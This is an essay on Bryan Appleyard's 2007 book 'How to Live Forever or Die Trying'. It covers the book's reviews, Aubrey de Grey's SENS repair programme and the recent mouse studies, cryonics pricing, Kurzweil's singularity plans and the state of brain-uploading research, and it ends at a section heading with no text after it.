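# Bryan Appleyard's How to Live Forever or Die Trying (2007)

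## The book, its author and its reviewers

*How to Live Forever or Die Trying: On the New Immortality* (2007), by the British journalist Bryan Appleyard, is about people who expect technology to end death by ageing. Appleyard meets them, explains the science they rely on, and argues that death gives human life its meaning. Simon & Schuster published the hardback in London in January 2007 and a paperback in October 2008. The hardback has 307 pages, with a bibliography and an index.

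The blurb, reprinted in RCW Literary Agency's *How To Live Forever Or Die Trying*, opens with a pop lyric about living for ever and soon comes to a forecast, credited to the believers, that the first person to reach the age of 1,000 has already been born. The next questions are whether people would still fall in love or have children if the believers are right, and whether they would still be human. Whether anyone can stop ageing is a different question from whether anyone should want to, and a reader can expect medicine to stop it one day and still hope that it never does. The reviewers did not always distinguish between these two questions.

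### An earlier quarrel with science

Appleyard, born in Manchester in 1951, studied at King's College, Cambridge, and worked until 1984 as financial news editor and deputy arts editor at The Times, according to RCW Literary Agency's *Bryan Appleyard*. IBPC's *Bryan Appleyard*, a note on him as a poetry judge in spring 2007, describes him as a special feature writer for The Sunday Times and three-time feature writer of the year at the British Press Awards. His earlier books included a life of the architect Richard Rogers, a novel, and a study of why people believe in aliens.

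Appleyard's earlier book *Understanding the Present* (1992) bears directly on the immortality book. It attacked the authority of science in modern culture, and most of it was history. In Kirkus Reviews' summary, the trouble started in 1609, when Galileo looked through a telescope. Observation and experiment replaced the reasoned authority that Thomas Aquinas had built out of Aristotle and Christianity, and the new method had no place for value or meaning. Descartes gave it a philosophy by splitting mind from matter, and Darwinism was its last and, for Appleyard, tragic expression. He thought science had done "appalling spiritual damage". He looked for a remedy in quantum physics, New Age science and the Green movement but found none. He proposed to "humble" science by treating it as one convention of knowing among others, arguing that it cannot account for self-consciousness or the soul,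 though people's own experience suggests that they may have both.

Antal, in a review with the same title as Appleyard's book *Understanding the Present*, calls the book a best-seller in England that readers both acclaimed and condemned. Shortly before it came out, Appleyard said on the radio that he was not against science. The reviewer for Philosophy Now could see why some people doubted him, since he also called science "cruel", "cold" and "corrosive". The philosopher Ian Hacking began his review, *His Father The Engineer*, with how widespread he saw such distrust of science to be in the prosperous English-speaking countries. He thought its most harmful effect was the shortage of science students.

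Readers of Appleyard's 1992 book would have expected him to be hostile to the immortalists in 2007, because their view of death is a very clear example of what he had complained about. They treat death as an engineering fault, while religion and philosophy had long treated it as a question about meaning.

### What "immortality" means here

An immortalist thinks that people can and should end death by ageing. *Deathist* is the immortalists' pejorative word for anyone who accepts death or thinks it valuable. Poole (2017) remarks in *No end in sight* that nobody needed such a word until somebody proposed an alternative to dying. Transhumanism is the wider view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. Many immortalists hold it, but a transhumanist may care more about implants or sharper minds than about living for centuries.

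The word *immortality* causes the most confusion. William Leith (2007), in *Death, be not proud*, reports that Appleyard rules out literal immortality, because a person whose body and brain never wore out could still die in a car crash or a fight. Appleyard uses the term medical immortality for freedom from death by ageing and disease. The scientist Steven Austad found that people have their lowest death rate at the age of 11, and calculated that if everyone kept that rate for good, they would live about 1,200 years on average.

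The evolutionary biologist Michael Rose makes a similar distinction in the Immortality Institute's *The Scientific Conquest of Death* (2004), a collection of essays from inside the movement. Rose counts an organism as immortal if its rates of survival and reproduction do not keep falling as it gets older, even though it can still die of infection or accident. Campaigners would have preferred a different word. In Fight Aging!'s *Longevity Meme Newsletter, January 29 2007* (2007), a writer who signs as Reason complained that journalists had come to use "immortality" as shorthand for a much longer healthy life. Appleyard's title, with its promise of living forever, probably encouraged this usage.

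### The people in the book

Much of the book is reportage. According to Peter Conrad's review, *Wake me up in a hundred years* (2007), Appleyard met would-be immortals at academic conferences and in obscure American research institutes. He also visited Tom Kirkwood, a British biologist of ageing who is more cautious about what is feasible. Appleyard combined the interviews with memoir, including childhood dreams and adolescent traumas that convinced Conrad of his dread of death, and with digressions on spirituality, alchemy, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and blogging. Another reviewer enjoyed the digressions, which included Descartes, Wittgenstein, Aquinas and Swedenborg, and thought they all led to one question for the reader: "am I a 'deathist' or an 'immortalist'?" That review survives as an unsigned extract on the campaigning blog Fight Aging!, among the January 2007 posts headed by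 *Nuts and Bolts of Tissue Engineering* (2007).

One of the immortalists Leith picks out is Bruce Klein of the Immortality Institute, an online organisation whose stated mission is "to conquer the blight of involuntary death". Klein calls death the "Silent Tsunami". About 100,000 people die every day, he says, and everyone accepts it, but people would act if a real wave were killing them. A deathist will say the two kinds of death differ in an important way, because a wave kills children along with their grandparents and cuts lives off halfway, while ageing kills people who have mostly had their turn. Klein's side would answer that the old person didn't want to die either, which is presumably why the mission statement includes the word "involuntary".

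Leith gives 100,000 as the count of everyone who dies, but Aubrey de Grey, talking to the journalist Stephen Phelan for *Who Wants To Live Forever?*, used the same figure for elderly people alone. The argument depends on de Grey's version, since a treatment for ageing would not help a child with malaria.

Klein had also commissioned the Immortality Institute's essay collection, whose contents page lists many of the topics Appleyard would cover three years later. The first half deals with the biology of ageing, stem cells, microscopic medical machines, digital copies of personality and the preservation of the brain by cold. The second half deals with ethics, theology and overpopulation. The editors also included doubters, with essays called "Some Problems with Immortalism" and "The Self-Defeating Fantasy", so the people Appleyard went to see had already heard the usual objections.

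Two of the contributors are also prominent in his book. De Grey, a computer scientist who began studying ageing in Cambridge, proposes to repair the body's accumulated damage as an engineer would, in a programme he calls Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, considers nature "dramatically suboptimal" and expects technology to redesign the human body.

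### What the reviewers made of it

Conrad thought Appleyard wrote with his usual acuteness, but he called the book a "hasty assemblage". He accused Appleyard of cannibalising magazine assignments and drifting off the subject when material ran thin, and he found anecdotes and data repeated. He thought even less of the interviewees. He described three of them without naming them, mostly by their hair, build and clothes, and asked who would want to share eternity with such people. He dismissed the experts as "shysters" peddling an American fantasy, but cited no case of anyone cheating a customer. Some of the ridicule came from Appleyard, including the phrase "aggressively scruffy", which Conrad took from the book's description of one immortalist.

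Leith had a very different impression. The cover, which shows the Reaper in a bow tie, had led him to expect jokes about mad scientists, but he called the book "serious, frightening, at times brilliant" and found nothing mocking in it. He thought the science was "scarily plausible" and Appleyard's summaries of it were very good. He was frightened by what would happen if the immortalists succeeded: marriages would go on for centuries, and the old would grow so rich on compound interest that the young couldn't get into the market. He also warned readers to watch themselves laughing at the immortalists, because the laughter would show them that they were more attached to death than they had supposed.

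In *On and On and On*, Alexander Waugh called the book a "concise, clear and phenomenally interesting account of the immortality industry". Waugh and Conrad may both be right about the prose, since a clear writer can still repeat himself. It is harder to call the book concise, given its duplicated anecdotes and detours into alchemy, and Conrad is more specific than Waugh on this point. Waugh thought that hardly anybody wants to live forever, because it would be boring, and that hardly anybody is willing to die either. He saw it as a paradox that people therefore look for ways to extend life in order never to die.

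The immortalists followed all this closely. On Fight Aging! a post titled "The Knee, It Jerks" treated Conrad's response as a knee-jerk reaction and praised Leith for having thought things through. A week or so later the newsletter recommended the book, or at least the discussion around it, before Reason had read it. The post was a little selective, since Leith was a good deal closer to the deathists than its extract suggests. The passages it admired come from the opening of his review, where he tells readers not to laugh. Further down he reaches what he calls "the scary part", and he finishes by suggesting that readers may end up feeling sorry for the Reaper.

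### Sceptic or believer?

These reviewers also disagree about Appleyard's own position. Conrad describes him as a sceptic, though a nervous one who would be glad to escape death. In *How to Live Forever or Die Trying, by Bryan Appleyard*, Steve Connor (2007), The Independent's science editor, describes him as a dupe who cannot tell speculation based on evidence from wishful thinking. Blind faith in science is an odd charge, given that Appleyard wrote *Understanding the Present*, but Connor thought it was perhaps only to be expected from someone who regards science as just another religion.

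Appleyard's remarks to Phelan, from around the time the book came out, help to explain how both readings arose. He called the defeat of ageing "the ultimate offer of science" and said that Americans usually accepted it, while the British tended to shrink from it. One woman in Cambridge told him that in theory she would take a pill to stay 29 forever. She changed her mind when he pointed out that she could not then have children, because a world without deaths would fill up. She had two daughters and couldn't imagine life without them. Appleyard thought this was perhaps a way of saying that love is stronger than death. The story only works if the listener accepts for the moment that the pill might exist.

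Appleyard told Phelan that de Grey was "a brilliant man" and also "naïve" about politics. De Grey expected the end of ageing to make the world more peaceful, while Appleyard thought some people would see it as an evil and that religious feeling could turn violent. He did not tell Phelan that the biology was wrong. His objection to the whole project was that "we love dying things, because that's what we are." In *Booking the Author*, a comic piece about publicising the book, The Jewish Chronicle sends its obituarist to interview him, but even there he describes his subject as "the possibility of immortality".

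He seems to have kept to this position. In a 2026 essay for Engelsberg Ideas, *Humanity's undying quest for immortality*, he wrote that de Grey "is not taken as seriously as he should be". He was less enthusiastic about frozen bodies, which no one has revived, and about copying a mind into a computer, which he thought would only produce a second person. He ended the essay with the line "We are human, death defines us."

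Appleyard was fairly open to the idea that medicine might one day stop ageing, but strongly opposed to the idea that people would be better off for it. Conrad responded mainly to the opposition and Connor mainly to the openness. But Connor's complaint has more force than this division suggests, because Appleyard had a reason to want the science to hold up. His argument that people ought to fear the end of ageing is urgent only if ageing may really end. By Connor's account, Appleyard himself says he is not qualified to assess the science.

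## The biological case for ending ageing

Appleyard's reason for taking the immortalists seriously begins with evolution. Leith recounts Appleyard's visit to Tom Kirkwood, who came up with the disposable soma theory in the bath (*soma* is Greek for body). Predators and other outside forces kill most animals while they are young, so a gene that kept the body in good repair into old age would do an animal very little good. Repair also uses energy that could go into breeding. As Friend (2025) puts it in *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, once an animal has reproduced, its body has no further evolutionary use.

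By the same logic, there was no evolutionary reason for death to be written into the genes. Cells die because of chance damage. Appleyard concluded, in a line Leith quotes, that "we do not die, we are killed", and he thought this changed everything. He could also point to living things that seem not to age, including the freshwater hydra, the germ cells that carry our genes, and certain fish. The review *Cellular Senescence* gives the example of the rougheye rockfish, which can live for 205 years without any apparent decline or rise in its death rate.

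The rockfish is good evidence that ageing is not a law of nature, but Appleyard's line makes stopping it look easier than it is. If ageing were a programme, there might be a single switch to turn off. Kirkwood's theory instead attributes ageing to evolutionary neglect, which would affect every part of the body, so we would expect many different faults. Although the theory removes one reason for thinking that ageing is inevitable, it also gives us a reason to think that ageing will be hard to stop.

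Some biologists, including David Gems and João Pedro de Magalhães, also doubt the premise that damage to cells is the main cause of ageing, as *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (García-Barranquero and Pérez-González, 2025) notes.

### De Grey's repair list

Aubrey de Grey accepts that ageing is damage and proposes to repair it. Metabolism, the chemistry that keeps a body alive, causes damage as a side effect, and the damage eventually causes disease. *Time to talk SENS* (de Grey, 2002) describes treating the diseases while the damage builds up as a "losing battle". De Grey doesn't want to alter metabolism, because it is too complex to adjust safely. Removing the damage would stop metabolism from leading to disease.

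On this view, a doctor can repair ageing without understanding how it happens. The cryonics advocate Robert Ettinger agreed in *New de Grey Book*, arguing that a repairer only needs to know what a mechanism is like when it works. He added that he and others had made the same point long before de Grey's "Eureka" moment in 2000.

De Grey lists seven kinds of damage. The surgeon Sherwin Nuland described them and the proposed repairs in *Do You Want to Live Forever?* (MIT Technology Review, 2005).

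| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Loss of cells that the body does not replace, as in the heart and brain | Growth factors, or regular infusions of engineered stem cells |
| Build-up of unwanted cells, such as excess fat cells and worn-out "senescent" cells | Drugs that make these cells destroy themselves, or an immune attack on them |
| Mutations in the chromosomes, which can cause cancer | New stem cells every ten years or so, without the gene for telomerase, an enzyme that cancer cells need to keep dividing |
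| Mutations in the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy | Copies of the 13 mitochondrial genes, placed in the safer DNA of the nucleus |
| Junk inside cells, which contributes to hardened arteries | Genes from soil bacteria for enzymes that digest the junk |
| Junk outside cells, such as the amyloid in the brains of people with Alzheimer's | A vaccine that prompts the immune system to clear it |
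| Cross-links between proteins, which stiffen tissues such as artery walls | Chemicals or enzymes that break the links and harm nothing else |

De Grey thinks the list is complete because nobody had found a new kind of damage in about twenty years. His 2002 version had nine entries, but he later merged two of them, the ageing of the hormone and immune systems, into the others. Nuland objected that researchers had not come close to solving any of the seven problems, and that phrases like "stimulate the immune system" might turn out to be little more than slogans. The third repair is especially drastic because some healthy tissues could not renew themselves without telomerase, so the patient would depend for life on new cells from a laboratory.

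### Two calculations

Steven Austad's figure of 1,200 years for the average lifespan, which Leith reports from the book, assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of an 11-year-old. When the yearly risk of death is constant, the mean lifespan is 1 divided by that risk, so a mean of 1,200 years implies a risk of about 0.083% a year. The median is lower, at about 830 years, because a few very long lives pull the mean up. About 43% of people would survive 1,000 years, so the believers' talk of thousand-year lives is arithmetically reasonable, provided that medicine can hold everyone's risk at that level.

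Afflictor's *The Average Life Expectancy Of Medical Immortals Would Be 5,775 Years* reports a much larger mean of 5,775 years, which a demographer calculated and Stephen Cave cited in his book *Immortality*. That mean implies a yearly risk of death of only about 0.017%, at which 84% of people would reach 1,000. The demographer assumed that medicine had abolished disease as well as ageing, leaving only accidents, whereas 11-year-olds sometimes die of illness. A difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point in yearly risk adds more than 4,500 years to the mean, so I would not treat either number as a forecast.

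According to de Grey, patients don't need all seven repairs at once to benefit, because each treatment only has to keep them alive until the next one arrives. Leith, who was 46, expected to live to 80 and was prepared to believe that the figure would be much higher by the time he got there. If it rises by a quarter of a year every year, his remaining 34 years shrink by only three-quarters of a year annually, so he lives for another 34 ÷ 0.75, or about 45, years and dies at about 91. If it rises by half a year every year, he dies at 114, and at nine-tenths of a year he reaches 386. At one full year, the threshold known as longevity escape velocity, he always has 34 years left, and at anything faster he has more left each birthday than he had the last. Most of the benefit comes very close to this threshold, and ordinary medical progress well below it adds only a decade or so.

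In *Escape Velocity*, De Grey (2004) put the threshold in terms of death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine cut the risk at every age by 10% a year, a person's risk would stay roughly constant as they aged. He calculated that if this continued indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

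Extending life indefinitely is difficult because people who lived to 150 might well develop kinds of damage that nobody has seen before. De Grey replies, in Times Higher Education's *Do you want to live to be 800?*, that a car built to last 15 years is no harder to keep going for 100 years than for 50. That may be true of cars, but doctors have no experience of treating 150-year-olds, whereas mechanics have worked on very old cars.

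### Connor's attack

Appleyard also compared people to cars, in a passage that Connor quotes. He wrote that mechanics can keep an old car going by replacing its parts, and that to deny the same of humans "is to imply that there is something special about them". Connor answered that humans are special because they are so complex. He put each cell at millions of times more complex than a car, and the body has many billions of cells, any one of which can turn cancerous and kill the person. He also pointed out that people don't commute in vintage cars, while a body gets hard use every day just from eating and breathing.

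Connor's second complaint was about de Grey's standing. He said Appleyard gave the impression that many distinguished scientists expected lives of several centuries, when such people were "far out on the fringe" and mainstream gerontologists treated SENS as something of a laughing stock. He also said the book summed up de Grey's ideas in less than two pages and played down the case against them. As proof he cited a letter that 28 scientists had signed in 2005.

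The letter was Warner, Anderson and colleagues' *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (2005), in *EMBO Reports*. In the passage Connor quotes, the signatories said that none of them believed plans to engineer the body against ageing had "the remotest chance of success". De Magalhães, on his website senescence.info, quotes a harsher line, that SENS "commands no respect at all within the informed scientific community". The signatories' main factual point was that none of de Grey's proposed repairs had ever lengthened any organism's life. They also feared that SENS would damage public trust in gerontology and draw money away from better research.

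The list of names is awkward for Appleyard, because it includes both Kirkwood and Austad. Kirkwood supplied the theory behind "we are killed" and Austad supplied the 1,200 years, but both rejected the programme that was supposed to follow from their work. Their position is consistent, because Kirkwood's theory explains why bodies wear out and Austad calculated what would happen if they stopped, but neither gave a method for stopping them. S. Jay Olshansky signed too, although earlier that year he had told Nuland that he was "a big fan of Aubrey" and that the field needed him.

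De Grey (2005) replied in the same issue with *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology*. He compared the signatories to Lord Kelvin, who had declared heavier-than-air flight impossible, and accused them of not having read his work. He did not dispute that no single repair had extended a life, but argued that the repairs would work only in combination. Henry Ford, he wrote, never warned customers that the parts of a car stay put when someone pours burning petrol on them one at a time.

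This is a fair reply to the letter's main point, but if no single failure counts against SENS, then only an experiment with many repairs at once can test it, and there was no such experiment in 2005. The reply also makes the plan more fragile, since every part has to work. De Magalhães notes that only about 20% of drugs succeed in clinical trials. If each of the seven repairs had one attempt at those odds, the chance of all seven succeeding would be about 1 in 78,000. That estimate is much too low, as researchers would try more than once, but needing every repair to work is still a real problem. De Magalhães compares this with cancer, which looks simple to an engineer because one only has to kill the cancer cells. Yet $100–300 billion of American research since 1971 had not found a reliable way to kill them and spare the healthy ones. SENS needs to do the same with several other types of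 cell.

### The Technology Review challenge

MIT Technology Review and de Grey's Methuselah Foundation had meanwhile offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". In *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?*, the blogger crabsallover (2010) reposted the verdict. Three of the five submissions met the terms, but the five judges, who included the genome scientist Craig Venter and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, decided that none of the three had proved the point. They thought the best was by Preston Estep and his colleagues, who still received half the money and gave it to the American Federation for Aging Research.

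De Grey's supporters took this as a win, but it was a narrow one. The wording put the whole burden of proof on the critics, and an idea can deserve debate and still be very unlikely to work. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote for the judges that SENS belonged to "a middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas" and that he would be surprised if most of de Grey's claims were right. Brooks was harder on the critics and doubted that they understood engineering.

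Estep (2006), in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, objected that the panel had no expert on ageing, and his team accused de Grey of misreporting evidence. De Grey had cited a mouse study as a sign that a type of change in gene activity slows with age. According to Estep, the graphs showed the change increasing at every age in normal mice and levelling off only in a mutant strain. The judges did not comment on this. De Grey also blamed the panel's lack of knowledge, but he thought it had made them too sceptical. In remarks reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *On the SENS Challenge Result*, he argued that people who had studied SENS only briefly were bound to doubt that it was feasible. Estep's complaint is stronger because he gave an example that readers could check.

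### Reason's reply to Connor

Reason, the Fight Aging! blogger who had recommended Appleyard's book before reading it, answered Connor in *Another Jerking Knee*. He argued that complexity affects how much work a task takes and what tools it needs but does not prove the task impossible, and that biologists manipulate very complex systems every day. He countered Connor's 28 signatories with the 57 who had signed a Scientists' Open Letter on Aging, the 148 people who had attended de Grey's second SENS conference, and the scientists who sent papers to his journal.

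He also accused Connor of lying about de Grey. Connor had meant to write that de Grey never mentions that none of his approaches has extended any organism's life, but he wrote "has failed to extend", and one reader congratulated de Grey on his 100% success rate. Even with that slip corrected, Connor's criticism was out of date, because de Grey had already discussed the point in his reply to the 28.

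I think Reason has the better argument on whether ending ageing is possible, and Connor on whether it is close. Nothing in Connor's review rules out repair in principle, and when he raises cancer he overlooks how many bodies hold it off for eighty years. But Appleyard was telling readers that medical immortality might come soon, and complexity is a very good reason to doubt a timetable. Reason's headcount is also weak evidence, because people can sign a letter about ageing research or go to a conference without believing that SENS will work. The 28 had said outright that it wouldn't. Even de Magalhães, who wants to cure ageing and thinks SENS has been good for the field, thinks it probably won't provide the cure.

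### Where the research stands

In 2004, de Grey saw a high probability that, with about $100 million a year, scientists could within ten years treble the remaining life of mice already two-thirds of the way through a normal lifespan. He calls this robust mouse rejuvenation. For humans, he estimated at least 25 years and possibly 100. No one had achieved the mouse result by 2014, and no one has since. De Grey can fairly say that the work never received the funding he specified. Ettinger put the Methuselah Foundation's total donations and pledges in 2007 at around $4.6 million.

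His present organisation, the LEV Foundation, has run the kind of combined experiment that his Henry Ford argument called for. Its *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* describes a study of 1,000 mice, which began treatment at about 19 months, roughly equivalent to age 60 in a person. They received different combinations of four treatments: the drug rapamycin, a drug to kill senescent cells, a gene therapy to lengthen telomeres (the caps on the ends of chromosomes), and stem cells from young donors. The last mouse died in February 2025, and the foundation called the result a "qualified win". More of the treated mice survived into late life, which raised the average lifespan, but the maximum showed no radical gain.

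Among the males, all four treatments together did better than rapamycin alone for most of the study, which gives de Grey some support. The results for females are more of a problem for him, because rapamycin alone did nearly as well as the full combination. Females that received everything except rapamycin did well for a year and then fell back to the level of the untreated mice. Rapamycin works on metabolism, an approach de Grey has always considered a dead end. The foundation says that the repairs worked but the damage came back, and that a single dose was too little. This may be right, and repeated doses would test it. Fight Aging!'s *Treatment of Aging Will Require Combined Therapies, But Haphazard Combination Doesn't Work* concluded that the foundation "seems to be proving their point", which is too favourable given the results for females.

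The target has also become easier. The foundation now wants to add twelve months to the lives of mice that would normally have about twelve left, doubling their remaining life, whereas de Grey once spoke of trebling it. A second study, with 2,000 mice and eight treatments, was to start in the second half of 2025 if funded. In *Progress at LEVF* (2025), LEV Foundation moved the main phase to around mid-2026 and the results to 2028. The study needs an estimated $5 million.

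De Grey's reputation has improved more than his results have. Friend writes that people once saw him as a "brilliant crackpot" and now compare him to Alfred Wegener, who was right about continental drift but couldn't explain how it worked. Appleyard still thinks de Grey deserves to be taken more seriously, but the gerontologist Raymond Tallis wrote in *Technoimmortalization* (2018) that biology scarcely supports de Grey's claims. De Grey was never the only optimist. Friend reports that in the 1990s Gordon Lithgow predicted on a bar napkin that mammals' lifespans would double within five years, and Simon Melov thought they would more than double. Both later signed the letter against SENS. Melov now says that the five-to-ten-year horizon for huge breakthroughs "has never gotten any closer".

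Other researchers have had more success with mice, though mostly by slowing ageing. Afshar (2026), in *Scientists find ways to extend mice's lives*, describes a study of four drugs and a low-calorie diet, all linked to longer life in mice by earlier work. After eight months, before any difference in survival appeared, the treated animals had a distinctive chemical signature in their tissues. If a similar signature turns up in people, researchers could test a treatment without waiting decades for the subjects to die. However, the mice were mostly male, and Friend notes that more than 80% of treatments tested in animals fail in humans.

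The most interesting human trial uses reprogramming, an approach that was not on de Grey's list. Reprogramming resets a cell towards a younger state, but it can cause tumours if it goes too far. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a doctor in California injected a reprogramming treatment called ER-100 into the eye of a man in his early 70s with advanced glaucoma. The trial could show whether the method is safe and helps one eye disease, which is still a long way from rejuvenating a whole person.

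Life expectancy is rising far too slowly for escape velocity. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, puts the gain at a couple of months per year, about a sixth of what is needed. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* gives a still lower figure for the United States, where recent growth has been about 0.05% a year, or roughly two weeks. Steele's headline therefore depends on a sharp acceleration. He quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. If gains in life expectancy also sped up tenfold, they would reach about twenty months per year, which would be enough. But they might not keep pace with progress in the laboratory. Eric Verdin, who heads the Buck Institute for Research on Aging, told Friend that the biological problems get exponentially harder as researchers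 go deeper.

Leith's case gives a rough measure of progress so far. He was 46 in January 2007 and expected to live to 80. If life expectancy had risen by a year every year since then, which is escape velocity, he would still have 34 years left today, nearly twenty years later. With gains of a couple of months a year, he has about 17.

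## Freezing, uploading and the singularity

De Grey's repairs may come too late for most people now alive, so immortalists have two fallbacks. One is to freeze the body until medicine can repair it. The other is to move the mind into a machine, which would leave no body to age.

### Cryonics

Cryonics means storing a body or head at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival. When Appleyard's book came out, the best-known seller was the Alcor Life Extension Foundation in Arizona. Conrad gives its prices as $150,000 (£76,000) for a body and £40,000 for a head in liquid nitrogen. He adds that Alcor recommended Florida as a place to die because a trained team could get there quickly to drain the customer's blood.

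At Conrad's exchange rate, preserving a head cost about $79,000. Alcor's *50th anniversary business model* lists it at $80,000 in 2022, so the price hardly changed in fifteen years, while the price for a whole body rose to $200,000. *The Total Cost of Biostasis* puts the minimum for a body at $220,000. These sums have to cover storage for an unknown length of time, and Alcor concedes that its pricing does not protect it against rising costs. One version of Alcor's membership terms puts $115,000 of a $200,000 payment towards the patient's long-term care. If that money earned 2% a year above inflation, it would yield $2,300 a year for as long as the fund and the organisation lasted.

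Cristina LePort, a cardiologist who has arranged her own preservation, explains in AARP that technicians replace the blood with a medical solution and cool the body to about −196°C, a temperature at which biological activity more or less stops. The process, called vitrification, aims to prevent the damaging ice crystals that form in ordinary freezing.

Revival is much harder. A doctor would have to warm the tissue without letting ice form, remove the solution, repair any damage from the hours around death, and cure whatever killed the patient. A patient who had only their head preserved would also need a new body. Somebody who died old would need a treatment for ageing as well, so cryonics still depends on something like de Grey's programme succeeding.

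Nobody has managed any of this for a human being. In his 2026 essay for Engelsberg Ideas, Appleyard describes James Bedford, a psychology professor who died in 1967 at 73 and left $100,000 for his preservation. Bedford is still in storage 59 years later. Appleyard quotes the cryonicist Max More as saying that the plan is to hold patients "for as long as it takes for technology to catch up".

Conrad called the experts in the book "shysters", but Alcor promises resuscitation only "if it becomes possible". A customer who reads its terms knows that the money buys storage and a chance of revival. Nobody has been revived yet, so nobody can reliably estimate that chance.

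### Kurzweil's route

Ray Kurzweil wants to avoid dying at all. He has a low opinion of nature's design, a detail Leith highlighted from the book, so he wants to replace the human body, whereas de Grey only wants to repair it.

The first of several stages in Kurzweil's plan is to stay alive by present means. The New York Review of Books describes *Transcend* (2009), a manual by Kurzweil and Terry Grossman with menus, exercises, blood tests and precise doses of supplements. In it, they promise that readers who keep up with medical knowledge can "live long enough to live forever". Kurzweil follows his own advice, and Resilience's *Ray Kurzweil, Evangelist of Techno-Immortality* (2024) reports that at 76 he was swallowing scores of pills a day.

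The next step is biotechnology, which would reprogram the body and reverse ageing. Microscopic robots called nanobots would then work inside the body and brain. Prospect's *Delusions of a "besotted technophile"* describes the last step as uploading, with a person's memory, personality and skills stored on a computer, where they would not decay. According to the notes on Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) in Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* and its companion page, people would make this move gradually, first adding machinery to their brains and only later leaving biology altogether.

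The singularity is supposed to make the later stages possible. In Fourmilab's account, it begins when computers surpass the human brain and start to design their own successors. Progress then becomes so fast that people could no more understand the results than a microbe could understand quantum field theory. Kurzweil expects this in 2045, when he would be 96 or 97, and the pills are meant to help him live that long.

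Smith (2017), a former editor of The BMJ, doubted in *Will I make it to 2045 and become immortal?* that he would live to 2045. He imagined an early download copying one tiresome part of his brain again and again, or mixing him up with Nigel Farage. He was glad he might be among the last people to die in the old-fashioned way. In *We Are the Borg*, The American Scholar's reviewer thought many of Kurzweil's predictions could come true "someday", but acknowledged that this verdict might look silly if he turned out to be ten years younger in the late 2030s.

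### How uploading would work

Uploading begins with a brain scan, and with present methods the brain has to be dead. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes the procedure. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The largest piece of human brain scanned in this detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. It contains some 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked 104 of them.

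Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first map of a worm's nervous system and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that rate, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost will fall to around $1 a neuron by 2030 and puts the budget for a human brain at $100 billion. The images alone would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

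The next step is to turn the map into a working model. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but electron microscopy reveals very little about the molecules that determine how strongly they affect one another. Researchers therefore record living brains as well. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Without such recordings, modellers would have to work out what each neuron does from its structure, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The problem is especially serious for cryonics customers such as Bedford, who left no recordings.

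Finally, a computer has to run the model, feed it sights and sounds, and turn its activity into speech or movement. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that simulating a human brain would need something like an entire data centre.

Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish between simulation and emulation. A simulation produces the right behaviour by any means, while an emulation produces it through the same internal causes as the original brain. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it will probably invent something. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

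By this standard, Kurzweil's plan to bring back his dead father would produce only a simulation. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) he describes nanobots collecting DNA from his father's bones or teeth and recollections from the brains of people who knew him. He accepts that a philosopher could deny that the result was his father, but argues that it would be more like his father than his father would be if he were still alive. That makes sense only if the result is compared with what the son remembers, and it would lack anything the father never told anyone.

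In Philosophy Now, Raymond Tallis doubts that even a perfect scan would be enough. He argues that a snapshot of a brain cannot capture how a person extends through time, with each memory tied to a past world and each plan to an expected future. This objection only partly applies to an emulation, which would keep running and carry its past in its connections, as a brain does. Tallis also asks how anyone would turn 0s and 1s back into experiences, which the engineers cannot answer.

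### The fly that walked

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, described a model of a fly's brain controlling a virtual body, called it "a real uploaded animal" and said its behaviour was 91% accurate. That figure appears to come from the 2024 brain model the company had built on, which got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. Those predictions were mainly about feeding and grooming, and the score does not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

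*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the demonstration worked. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates sensory neurons in the brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program reads a few hand-picked neurons and converts their activity into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". Software that can already generate walking and grooming movements then moves the legs. A short list of rules (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed) would have produced much the same video.

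Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly and trained the combination to walk, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. A walking virtual fly is therefore poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed that the company's creation was not a full copy. Andregg had also said that it could not form long-term memories, which would be a serious defect in a human upload.

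Meanwhile, serious work on brain mapping has continued. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. According to the McGovern Institute, researchers expect a map of a mouse's brain to take another 10 to 15 years. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that it would cost $7–21 billion just to have people check the tracing of a mouse's neurons.

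### The copy objection

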